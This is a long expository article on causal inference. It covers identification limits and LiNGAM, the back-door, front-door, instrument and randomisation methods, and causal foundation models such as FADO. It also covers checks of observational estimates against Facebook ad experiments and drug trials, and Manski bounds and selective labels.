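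*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information about interventions can be missing from observational data. One of its constructions, with sizes chosen here for illustration, has a fair coin, ten variables that copy the coin, and ten lamps. Each lamp is on exactly when the coin and all the copies connected to it equal 1. Without intervention, all 21 variables always agree, whatever the connections. There are 100 possible connections, and so about 10³⁰ possible wirings, and a learner that only observes can do no better than guess among them. Ten experiments, one for each copy, are enough to find the wiring, because setting a copy to 0 turns off every lamp connected to it while the other lamps still come on half the time. This is an extreme case, since the variables never disagree without intervention. Emadi also proves that when the noise terms are independent and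 every combination of values can occur, almost nothing more needs to be specified about interventions once it is known which variables directly affect which.

Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but this does not let them learn the system itself from records alone, however many there are. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, studied structural causal models in which every function is a neural network. They proved that for any system whose variables take finitely many values, some such model reproduces all three levels exactly. They also proved that the hierarchy theorem still applies to these models. In the supplement survey, one network model would match the first account and another the second, and both would fit the data equally well, whatever their size. Xia and colleagues therefore restrict the networks to a causal diagram, a drawing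 of which variables may affect which, that comes from outside the data. Their algorithm decides whether the diagram and the data together determine an effect, and estimates the effect if they do.

### When the shape of the noise reveals the direction

The data can also leave open which of two variables is the cause. Suppose X and Y are Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = 0.6X + e, where e is Gaussian noise with variance 0.64, independent of X. The reverse model, X = 0.6Y + e′, where e′ is Gaussian noise with the same variance, independent of Y, gives the same joint distribution, because means, variances and the covariance determine a joint Gaussian distribution and the covariance is 0.6 in both models. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.6 on average in the first model but has no effect on Y in the second.

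Other kinds of noise can make the competing explanations distinguishable. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let e be 0.8 or −0.8. The variances and slope are the same as before, but only four combinations of values occur, all equally often.

| X | Y | Left over forwards, Y − 0.6X | Left over backwards, X − 0.6Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.16 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.12 |
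| −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

When we predict Y from X, the leftover noise is 0.8 or −0.8 equally often, whatever X is. If we predict X from Y instead, the noise is small when Y is extreme and large when Y is near zero. A model whose noise is independent of its input therefore fits only when predicting Y from X.

Shimizu and colleagues used this asymmetry in a 2006 method called LiNGAM. It assumes linear effects, no causal loops, and non-Gaussian noise terms that are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. In *FADO* (2026), Flaxman, Carr and colleagues ran it on simulated systems with five candidate causes. The correlation between its estimates and the true effects was 1.00 with non-Gaussian noise and 0.39 with Gaussian noise. The correlation was 0.76 with a hidden common cause and 0.31 with strongly nonlinear mechanisms. The method would not help with the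 supplement survey, because the noise there flips values instead of adding to them and exchanging X and Y leaves the table unchanged.

### Four ways to identify an effect

Suppose now that the supplement does have some benefit. Half of people look after their health (U = 1), and 75% of them take the supplement, compared with 25% of the others. The supplement raises the level of a nutrient in the blood, which is high (M = 1) in 90% of takers and 10% of non-takers. The probability of being well is 0.2 + 0.4U + 0.2M. If everybody took the supplement, 58% would be well, and if nobody did, 42% would, so the true effect is 16 percentage points. In a survey that records only supplement use (X) and wellness (Y), 68% of takers and 32% of non-takers are well, a difference of 36 percentage points.

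**Back-door adjustment** requires a record of U. Among takers, 78% of the people who look after their health are well and 38% of the others. The survey's 68% weights these figures 75 to 25, because that is the mix among takers. Weighting them by the population's mix, half and half, gives the correct 58%:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_u P(Y | X = x, U = u) P(U = u).

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) sets out the assumptions. The recorded variables must account for all the confounding, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Every kind of person must have some chance of each treatment. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and the treatment must not come in hidden versions with different effects. The second assumption fails in the original pair of accounts, where X and U always match. Recording U would not help there, because nobody who looks after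 their health goes without the supplement.

Adjusting for every available variable is also unsafe. The supplement's whole effect passes through M, so adjusting for M would remove that effect from the estimate. In simulations by Flaxman and colleagues, one variable affected the outcome only through a second, with a true effect of 1.08 on their scale. A regression that included both variables gave an estimate of zero for the first. In another test, the regression gave an estimate of 1.64 for a variable that was a result of the outcome and had no effect on it.

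**The front-door formula** uses M and does not need U. Taking the supplement raises the share of people with a high nutrient level by 80 points. Among takers, those with a high level are 20 points more likely to be well, and the same is true among non-takers. Multiplying 0.8 by 20 gives 16 points. In general,

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, m) P(x′).

The formula assumes that X affects Y only through M and that no hidden variable confounds M with either X or Y. The records cannot confirm these assumptions, because they are equally consistent with a model that has no hidden variable, in which the supplement also acts directly and the probability of being well is 0.3 + 0.2X + 0.2M. The true effect would then be 36 points, but the formula would still give 16.

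**An instrument** is a variable that changes the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the manufacturer mails vouchers to a random half of the population, and 60% of people with a voucher take the supplement, compared with 40% of those without. Then 51.6% of people with a voucher are well, compared with 48.4% of those without. The vouchers raised uptake by 20 points and wellness by 3.2 points, so the estimated effect of the supplement is 3.2 / 0.2 = 16 points. Rainfall was the instrument in Koopmans's demand example.

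The voucher must be independent of the hidden causes, change uptake, and not affect health except through uptake. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) add the condition that the treatment and the hidden cause contribute separately to the outcome, as they do here. Stith and colleagues note that without some such condition, an instrument may give only a range for the effect.

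**Randomisation** assigns the supplement by coin flip. U is then equally common in both groups, and comparing them gives 58% and 42% directly. Nobody has to record the confounders or even know what they are. The comparison does require that people follow their assignment and that everyone's outcome is available. If some people don't follow their assignment, the assignment can still serve as an instrument.

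Randomising one variable identifies only that variable's effects. Flaxman and colleagues used data from a laboratory light tunnel whose operators set every lamp and filter at random. Regression recovered the lamps' effects well, estimating the blue light's effect at 1.58 when the true value was 1.70. But a sensor that only responded to the light had an association of 1.38 with the outcome, despite having no effect on it. Adjustment based on the tunnel's known wiring reduced this association to 0.03.

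### Many causes and one hidden variable

In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), Wang and Blei proposed a way to adjust for hidden confounding. Suppose the survey asks about fifty supplements. People who look after their health take many of them, so the supplements are correlated, and those correlations carry information about U. An analyst can fit a model in which a single hidden variable explains the correlations, estimate that variable for each person, and adjust for the estimate. The method is attractive in genetics, where ancestry influences thousands of gene variants. Part of it can be checked by testing whether the model of the causes fits the data.

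*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two counterexamples. In the first, all relationships are linear and Gaussian. The correlations among the causes don't determine the scale of the hidden variable, and different scales imply different effects. In a numerical example, the data were compatible with effects almost twice as large as the true ones and with effects of the opposite sign. Adding more causes does not necessarily shrink this range relative to the size of the effects.

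The second counterexample assumes that the distribution of U can be worked out exactly from the causes. In a small version, 30% of the population look after their health. Among people who take a particular combination of supplements, half look after their health and half are well, but the data don't show whether these are the same people. Giving everybody the combination would leave 30% of the population well if they are the same people, and 70% if the well people are all in the other half.

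With enough supplements, the analyst could work out U for each individual, but only if the two kinds of people take different combinations. If careless people never take forty supplements, the data don't show what forty supplements do to a careless person, so back-door adjustment fails for the same reason as when X and U always matched. D'Amour's theorem applies whether or not U can be worked out. If nothing restricts how the outcome depends on the causes and the hidden variable, the effects are identified only when there is no confounding.

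D'Amour also fitted such a model to 15,000 simulated records. A weak penalty of the kind analysts routinely add to stabilise a fit could move the estimate anywhere in the range the data allowed. The penalty made little difference when D'Amour added two proxy variables that depended on the hidden variable but had no causal connection with the treatments or the outcome. Even then, the estimates varied considerably between simulations.

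Wang and Blei gave their fullest reply to similar counterexamples by Ogburn and colleagues, arguing that these violated the assumptions of their theorems. The theorems require that no hidden variable affects only one of the causes, and that the value of the shared hidden variable can be determined from the causes. They also either limit which combinations of causes are compared or assume that the causes and the hidden variable contribute separately to the outcome. These results are compatible with D'Amour's theorem, which applies when there are no such restrictions. Having many causes is not enough to identify their effects, and D'Amour points out that the data can't be used to check the parts of the added assumptions that determine the answer.

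### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

To train a causal foundation model, developers instead write a program that generates random structural causal models. For each one, the program produces a table of observational data and uses that model's equations to compute the true effects of interventions. The foundation model, a neural network, learns to predict these effects from the table alone. Once trained, it can estimate effects from a new table in about a second, without the user having to choose an adjustment formula.

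FADO, by Flaxman and colleagues, is a network of this type with 14.2 million parameters. For each column of a table, it estimates how much the average outcome would change, in standard deviations of the outcome, if somebody moved that column from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Flaxman and colleagues tested it on 200 new systems from each of the eleven families in its training data, with five candidate causes and 512 rows per table. In the results below, the baseline uses the plain correlation between each column and the outcome.

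| Family of simulated systems | FADO's correlation with true effects | Baseline's correlation | FADO's average error where the true effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Linear, some columns two-valued | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Linear, some columns in 2–5 levels | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Linear with squared terms | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Sums of powers up to the cube | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
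| Sums of smooth bumps | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Random smooth functions (Gaussian process) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Random neural networks | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Yes-or-no treatment | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Linear, hidden common cause | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Random neural networks, hidden common cause | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The correlation is lowest, at 0.74, for linear systems with a hidden common cause, as the theory suggests. This is still much better than the baseline, so the network may appear to have partly overcome the problem.

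Flaxman and colleagues explain that training such a network to minimise squared error pushes it towards the Bayesian average, with the simulator's mix of systems as the prior. If the effect is identified within that mix, the ideal average converges on the true effect as the table grows, under some technical conditions. Otherwise it settles on a prior-weighted average, like the 7.5% in the infection survey.

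They illustrate this with the two Gaussian models from earlier, in which the slope of 0.6 fits whether X causes Y or Y causes X. On FADO's scale, the effect of X is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. With equal prior weights, the Bayesian average is 0.6. These are the squared errors with 2,048 rows.

| Estimator | If X causes Y | If Y causes X | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
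| Association between X and Y | 0.001 | 1.442 | 1.442 |
| Always zero | 1.440 | 0.000 | 1.440 |

No estimator can have an error below 0.36 in its worse case. More rows help only if the estimator converges to the correct value. The error of the association falls from about 0.016 at 100 rows to 0.001 at 2,048 and continues towards zero if X causes Y, but it stays at about 1.44 if Y causes X. The Bayesian average has an error of 0.36 with any number of rows.

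Flaxman and colleagues also compared trained networks at different sample sizes, with one network matched to linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and another to linear systems with Gaussian noise. Their proofs imply that, as the sample grows, an ideal network's error can fall to zero on the non-Gaussian systems but levels off on the Gaussian ones at the remaining spread among equivalent systems. The difference is already large at 512 rows. Two small networks, each trained for 15,000 steps on one kind of system, reached correlations of 0.97 on non-Gaussian systems and 0.77 on Gaussian ones. With five candidate causes, Gaussian data determine the direction of some effects, which accounts for part of the 0.77. Regularities in the simulator can account for more, because it generated both the training and test systems, so the network's prior was right for the test systems.

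Standard error bars measure only the uncertainty that more rows of data would remove, so they don't show when an effect is unidentified. Flaxman and colleagues computed 95% intervals by re-running FADO on random resamples of each table's rows. For variables that affected the outcome, the intervals contained the true effect 83% of the time in identified linear systems but only 25% of the time in unidentified ones.

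The prior therefore determines the part of the answer that the data do not. For the two Gaussian models, the ideal estimate from the same table would be 1.08 if the simulator made X the cause in 90% of otherwise equivalent cases, and 0.12 if it did so in 10%.

Developers disagree about what to do with this freedom. According to Stith and colleagues, the designers of the Do-PFN model deliberately included unidentified systems so that the network would report more uncertainty when there might be hidden confounders. Ma and colleagues object that estimates from such a mixture generally fail to converge on the truth even when the user's own problem is identified. They trained separate networks for back-door, front-door and instrument problems. On simulated front-door problems, these networks had an average error of 0.85, compared with 1.27 for Do-PFN. However, the user has to pick the right network,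 which means choosing the assumption. Given the supplement survey with only X and Y, an ideal back-door network would converge on an effect of 36 points, with growing confidence, when the true effect was 16.

A simulator may also fail to resemble the user's data. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a marketing experiment that had e-mailed randomly chosen customers and added a column equal to the outcome plus noise. Changing this column could not affect the outcome, but FADO estimated an effect of 1.03. It had correctly estimated zero in simulated systems where the outcome caused the column. In the marketing data, it also estimated the effect of the e-mail as −0.01, whereas the randomised comparison gave 0.22. The researchers could tell that both estimates were wrong because they had made the column themselves and the e-mails had gone out at random.

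## Observational estimates checked against randomised experiments

Researchers can check any observational method against randomised results, as Flaxman and colleagues did with the marketing e-mails. They take a question that a randomised experiment has already answered, hide the experiment's control group, and use the observational method to estimate the effect from the remaining records. Comparing this estimate with the experiment's result can show how far off it is when the recorded variables don't account for all the confounding.

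The economist Robert LaLonde introduced the design in 1986 with data from the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American job training programme that had assigned places at random. He kept the trainees but replaced the experiment's control group with people from other sources, such as a survey of the general US population. Standard econometric methods often failed to reproduce the experimental result. The replacement groups made matching that result especially hard. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) note in *Close Enough?* that the programme served disadvantaged workers without basic job skills, and that most people in the survey would have had no use for it.

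### 663 advertising experiments on Facebook

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer took their comparison group from the same audience as the people who saw the ad. They analysed 663 large experiments that US advertisers started on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020, which contained about 7.9 billion user-experiment observations. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's audience into a test group and a control group. Users in the test group saw the ad if it won the automatic auction for a space on their page. If it won the auction for a user in the control group, Facebook showed that user the runner-up instead.

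Suppose 80% of a test group see an ad, and 1.1% of them buy the product, compared with 0.5% of those who don't see it. Overall, 0.98% of the test group buy, compared with 0.9% of the control group. The ad therefore adds 0.08 percentage points across the test group, or 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1 points among the people who saw it. Without the ad, 1% of those people would have bought, so the lift (the increase relative to that rate) is 10%. This calculation uses the random assignment as an instrument, as with the supplement vouchers. An advertiser without a control group could only compare 1.1% with 0.5%, and would estimate a lift of 120%.

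People who see an ad differ from people who don't in ways that also affect what they buy. Heavy internet users see more ads and shop more online, and the ad auction favours users who Facebook predicts will respond. To adjust for this, Gordon and colleagues had over 5,000 features for each user, including age, interests, recent activity and up to a month of earlier dealings with the advertiser. They also had Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond, which is a major factor in who wins the auction.

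They tried two methods of adjustment. Stratified propensity score matching predicts each user's probability of seeing the ad, sorts users into 100 bands by that probability, and compares exposed and unexposed users within each band. Double machine learning also predicts the outcome. Let e(X) be the predicted probability that a user with features X sees the ad, g(X) the predicted probability that the user would buy without seeing it, Y whether the user bought, and N₁ the number of exposed users. In its standard form, the estimated effect on exposed users is

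(1/N₁) × [ Σ_exposed (Y − g(X)) − Σ_unexposed (e(X) / (1 − e(X))) × (Y − g(X)) ].

The first sum compares what exposed users did with what the model predicts they would have done without exposure. The second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on unexposed users. Suppose exposed and unexposed users have identical features, and 1.1% of the exposed users buy, compared with 1% of the unexposed. If the model predicts that 0.8% would buy without exposure, the first sum gives an effect of 0.3 percentage points. But the unexposed users' purchase rate is 0.2 points higher than predicted, and subtracting this error gives the correct effect of 0.1 points.

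Without the correction, the estimate would be biased, because machine learning models are designed to smooth their predictions. To avoid overfitting, Gordon and colleagues split the users into three parts and made the predictions for each part with models trained on the other two. They trained more than 10,000 deep neural networks in all. Neither step helps if exposed users buy more for a reason that the features don't capture, because the errors on unexposed users are then the wrong correction.

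Most experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. These are the median lifts.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but its median estimates were still about three to five times the experimental ones. Its errors in individual campaigns were larger than these medians suggest, because it sometimes underestimated the effect. The median absolute error was 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final steps. Noise in the experiments can't explain errors this large, since three quarters of the experiments had at least an even chance of detecting a 10% lift.

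Adjustment removed some of the confounding. Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases, and it cut the error by at least half in more than half of them. Without the experiment, however, an advertiser could not have known which cases those were.

Gordon and colleagues believe that the remaining error is more a problem with the data than with the models. Whether someone sees an ad depends on whether it enters an auction, whether it wins, and whether the person scrolls far enough. Facebook updates its predictions throughout a campaign, and the competing bids change too. But the user features used in the adjustment mostly dated from the Sunday before the campaign, and the estimated probability of a response came from the user's first auction. Suppose somebody starts looking for running shoes on the tenth day. Facebook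 raises its estimate that they will respond, the shoe ad begins to win auctions, and the person buys shoes they might have bought anyway. The data used in the adjustment don't include this change. Platforms typically don't keep auction records that would, because there are billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish how much of the error it accounts for. It is supported by the finding that campaigns with more accurate outcome models did not have consistently smaller errors. Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a system for buying ads, kept detailed records of the bids, and used them to recover an experimental result. But replacing matching with double machine learning reduced the error without any new data, so the choice of model also mattered. Among the tenth of early-step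 comparisons with the largest true lifts, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from −84% to 1,634%, which suggests unstable estimation in addition to any hidden confounding. Adding the auction records for the same campaigns would show how much hidden confounding and unstable estimation each contribute to the error.

### Using experiments as training data

The same researchers later used experiments to train a model, not just to check one. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) treated each campaign as one training example. The inputs were facts an advertiser would have without a control group, and the label was the effect the experiment had found, measured as extra conversions per dollar. A conversion is whatever action the advertiser wanted, such as a purchase. They trained a random forest,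 which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,226 examples from 998 experiments.

One input was the number of last-click conversions, a common industry measure that credits an ad with a purchase if the buyer's last ad click was on that ad and happened within, say, seven days before the purchase. It counts people who would have bought anyway and misses people who saw the ad but didn't click. The table shows how well different inputs predicted the effects of campaigns held out from training. An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average effect every time.

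| Basis for the prediction | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Model using campaign settings, such as budget and audience | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the average outcome in the test group | 0.46 |
| The same, plus seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| Model using all available inputs | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions are a poor measure at face value but a valuable input, because their bias is fairly regular. On average they overstated the effect by a factor of 1.33, but they put campaigns in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The factor was about 1.2 in online retail and 2.0 in travel, so roughly 1,000 extra conversions would show up as 1,200 last-click conversions in online retail and 2,000 in travel. The model can learn these corrections because the experiments measure the true effect. This rescaling, which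 the face-value measure lacks, probably accounts for a good part of the rise from 0.19 to 0.88.

Some variables that would bias an adjusted estimate are useful here. A hidden characteristic that affects who sees an ad, who clicks and who buys will bias a comparison of individuals, but it also makes the campaign's totals informative about the ad's effect. The model does not need to separate these influences because the experiments' control groups already isolate the ad's effect. This success is consistent with the earlier study's failure because the training data now included interventions.

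The method assumes that campaigns run as experiments produce the same kinds of records as ordinary campaigns, that the experiments are representative of the campaigns the model is applied to, and that the relation between inputs and effects stays the same. Gordon and colleagues tested the last two assumptions by leaving groups of campaigns out of the training data.

| Campaigns to predict | R-squared with similar campaigns in training | R-squared without them |
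|---|---|---|
| By a given advertiser | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Aimed mainly at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Run in 2020, when training used only 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| In travel | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| By small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The last row is less certain because it is based on only 55 examples from small advertisers. The first row also affects how to interpret the headline figure of 0.88, because many campaigns contributed several outcomes, and a random split can put one outcome in the training data and another from the same campaign in the test data. For an advertiser new to the platform, 0.72 is the better guide. R-squared also depends on the number of experiments, falling to 0.72 with 400 training examples and 0.37 with 50.

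The relation may not hold at all for search advertising, because people who search for a product often already intend to buy it. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which eBay stopped its Google search ads in some cities and kept them in others. The company had believed that the ads brought in sales, but the measured return on the spending was −63%. Without the ads, people clicked on eBay's free search results. People mostly come to Facebook to browse, so a model trained on campaigns there would have no basis for discounting eBay's clicks so heavily.

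### Drug trials repeated with insurance records

The evidence from medicine is more favourable. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using American insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). For each trial, the researchers recorded the eligibility criteria, treatments, outcome and length of follow-up. They then looked for patients in the claims data who met the criteria and had just started one of the treatments. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol publicly before comparing outcomes.

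| | All trials | 16 closest emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

For several trials, adjusting the observational estimate removed most of a large bias. LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, found a hazard ratio of 0.87, meaning that heart attacks and similar events occurred at a 13% lower rate among people taking the drug. Claims data gave 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after. EMPA-REG, another diabetes trial, found a hazard ratio of 0.86, and the observational estimate was 0.63 before adjustment and 0.83 after.

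The choice of comparison group helps explain why these studies did better than the Facebook ones. Two thirds of the trials compared one active drug with another, so doctors had decided to treat the patients in both groups. The Facebook studies compared people whom an automated system had picked out as likely buyers with people it had mostly passed over. The drug studies did worse when the groups were less alike. Insurance records contain no placebo group, so the researchers instead used people starting a drug that should not affect the outcome. For SAVOR-TIMI, that drug belonged to a much cheaper class, and its users probably differed from those taking the trial drug in income and circumstances that claims data record poorly. The trial found a hazard ratio of 1.00, but the database study found 0.81 even after matching.

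Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, so the correlation of 0.82 is weak evidence about drug questions in general. They also divided the trials into closer and less close emulations after the fact, and removing one or two unusual pairs could shift the overall correlation to anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86. The most convincing cases are CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, two trials that were still running when the database results were produced. The results of both trials later agreed with the database results on all three measures in the table.

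A trial and a database study may disagree because they estimate different effects, even when hidden confounding isn't the cause. IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, found a ratio of 0.85 in favour of the treatment, while the database study found 1.13 against it. Patients entering the trial had to give up their existing maintenance drugs. Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) includes an example of this "take-away-what-works" design, in which 38% of patients had previously been on triple therapy. If patients get worse after losing a drug that was helping them, a treatment that fully replaces it looks better by comparison. Patients in ordinary care rarely stop a drug to meet a requirement like this, so claims data provide little evidence about the effect of treatment after such a withdrawal.

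Claims data also omit drugs given in hospital, which is a problem when the treatment works in the first few days. Patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants do, so a database study can miss benefits that take a long time to appear. A reanalysis by Heyard and colleagues, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that these two differences, together with the withdrawal of earlier treatment, accounted for much of the variation in disagreement among 29 of the pairs. The design differences were not randomly assigned, though, so they could also be correlated with differences in confounding. Wang and Schneeweiss say emulation differences, chance and residual confounding are hard to separate.

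### Agreement on average and in individual studies

A broader review suggests that RCT-DUPLICATE's overall correlation was higher than usual. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including many from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. On average, the emulations showed almost no bias. Dividing each emulation's ratio by the trial's gave a pooled value of 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.03.

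An average near 1 is less reassuring for someone with a single question, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 41% of the pairs, the emulation's estimate differed from the trial's by at least 20%. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which analysed 29 earlier reviews, found the same pattern in less carefully matched studies. The median ratio was 0.92, but 43.2% of the comparisons met its definition of an extreme difference. Some of this scatter is due to chance in both the trials and the observational studies, so it overstates the error from confounding alone.

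Published comparisons may also overstate how well observational studies agree with trials. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the 2026 review had a publicly registered protocol, and researchers who already know a trial's result can adjust their choices until they match it, or leave a mismatch unpublished. Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In its 16 comparisons, the observational studies markedly overestimated the benefits, with a pooled ratio of 1.31 for mortality. Those studies did not set out to copy a trial's design, which may explain part of the gap. More emulations completed before the trial reports, as was done for CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, would show how much of the gap comes from researchers knowing the trial's result.

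## Missing outcomes, selected samples and bounds

The advertising and drug studies recorded an outcome for nearly everyone, but many datasets don't. A lender, for example, finds out whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants and 10% of those default. What share of all applicants would default if the lender approved everybody?

Out of every 100 applicants, a lender gave loans to 60, and 6 of those defaulted. The other 40 were refused, so the records contain no information about whether they would have repaid. The overall default rate would be 6% if all 40 had repaid and 46% if all 40 had defaulted, and every rate in between fits the records equally well. With a million applications, the lender would know the two ends of this range very precisely, but the range would still be 40 percentage points wide.

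The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind around 1990. Let a be the share of people with a recorded outcome, d the default rate among them, and r the unknown rate among everyone else. The overall rate is ad + (1 − a)r, and r can be anything from 0 to 1, so

ad ≤ overall rate ≤ ad + (1 − a).

The width of the range is 1 − a, the share of people whose outcome is missing. Analysts who report only 10% assume that r equals d. That would mean the loan officers are no better than chance at spotting bad risks, which the lender presumably doesn't believe.

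### Bounds on a treatment effect

In any question about a treatment's effect, everyone has a missing outcome, the one they would have had under the other treatment. In the supplement example, half the population took the supplement, and 68% of takers and 32% of non-takers were well. If everyone had taken it, takers would contribute 34 percentage points to the share who are well and non-takers between 0 and 50, for a total between 34% and 84%. If no one had taken it, the same reasoning gives 16% to 66%. The effect is the difference between these two unknown shares, so it lies between 34 − 66 = −32 points and 84 − 16 = +68 points, a range that includes the true effect of 16 points.

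This range is 100 points wide, as it is for any yes-or-no outcome. The range for "everybody takes it" is as wide as the share of non-takers, and the range for "nobody takes it" is as wide as the share of takers. The effect is the difference between these two unknowns, so the width of its range is the sum of the two shares, which is 100%. Before seeing any data, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the data cut the range exactly in half. The range also always includes zero, because its upper end is the share of people who either took the supplement and are well or didn't take it and are unwell, and its lower end is minus the share of everyone else. Without further assumptions, observational data on a yes-or-no outcome can therefore never rule out an average effect of zero.

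*Partial Identification* (Mendez, 2026) simulates a job-training programme in which 63.6% of trained workers found jobs, compared with 25.4% of the others. Previous work experience, which the data don't include, made people more likely both to enrol and to find a job. The true effect was 27 percentage points, and the bounds ran from −30 to +70. They stayed 100 points wide for samples from 100 to 5,000 workers. An optimisation program that searched for the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data found the same bounds, so a better method of calculation could not have narrowed them.

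### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Suppose we assume that the supplement never makes anyone unwell. Everybody who is well without it would then also be well with it, so the effect can't be negative and the range shrinks to 0 to 68 points. This is a monotonicity assumption, because it fixes the direction in which the treatment can work. We might also assume that takers are healthier to begin with, meaning that they would be at least as likely as non-takers to be well if both groups took the supplement, and also if neither did. Then at most 68% of people would be well if everybody took it, and at least 32% if nobody did. The range is now 0 to 36 points, and its upper limit is the raw difference between the groups. Both assumptions are true in the example, but the survey could not have confirmed either.

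Similarly, if the lender's rejected applicants are at least as risky as its approved ones, the overall default rate is between 10% and 46%.

A sensitivity parameter lets the strength of the assumption vary gradually. Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of default can differ between rejected and approved applicants, in either direction. The odds among approved applicants are 1/9. If Γ = 2, the odds among rejected applicants are between 1/18 and 2/9, so their default rate is between 5.3% and 18.2%.

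| Γ | Default rate among rejected applicants | Default rate among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.3–18.2% | 8.1–13.3% |
| 5 | 2.2–35.7% | 6.9–20.3% |
| 10 | 1.1–52.6% | 6.4–27.1% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 6–46% |

If the lender can tolerate a default rate of 15%, approving everybody is safe as long as Γ is below about 2.6. The lender can't determine Γ from its own records, but other evidence, such as the applicants' history with other lenders, might help show whether the rejected applicants' odds of default could be more than 2.6 times as high.

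*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of treatment-effect models in which Γ limits how far a hidden confounder's distribution among treated people can differ from its distribution in the whole population. The lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest effects among models that respect this limit and reproduce the distribution of the data. Like FADO, the method trains a network on simulated systems, but the network predicts these two bounds instead of the effect. The researchers decided against predicting the effect and reading a range off the network's uncertainty, because even unlimited data would reveal only the two bounds, and where the network placed the effect between them would depend entirely on the simulator.

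An assumption that narrows the bounds can be false without the results showing it. Mendez also tried limiting the confounder's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, to 0.1. This gave bounds of −23 to +45 points, about a third narrower, and they contained the true effect in all 100 repetitions of the simulation. But the simulation's equations imply that work experience has an entropy of about 0.7 bits once training and employment are known. The limit was therefore too low by a factor of seven, so the bounds were not guaranteed to contain the true effect.

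### Selective labels in bail and lending

Missing outcomes are a particular problem when comparing an algorithm with the people whose decisions produced the data. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Only released defendants can fail to return to court. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge detained, the court records don't show whether that defendant would have returned.

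Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial way around this, which works if courts assign similar cases to different judges. Suppose one lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and "detains" the 20 riskiest. That leaves 70 released, the same number as the strict judge, and all 70 outcomes are on record. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 failed to appear than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm did better at that level of strictness. The method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release any of the ten people the lenient judge detained.

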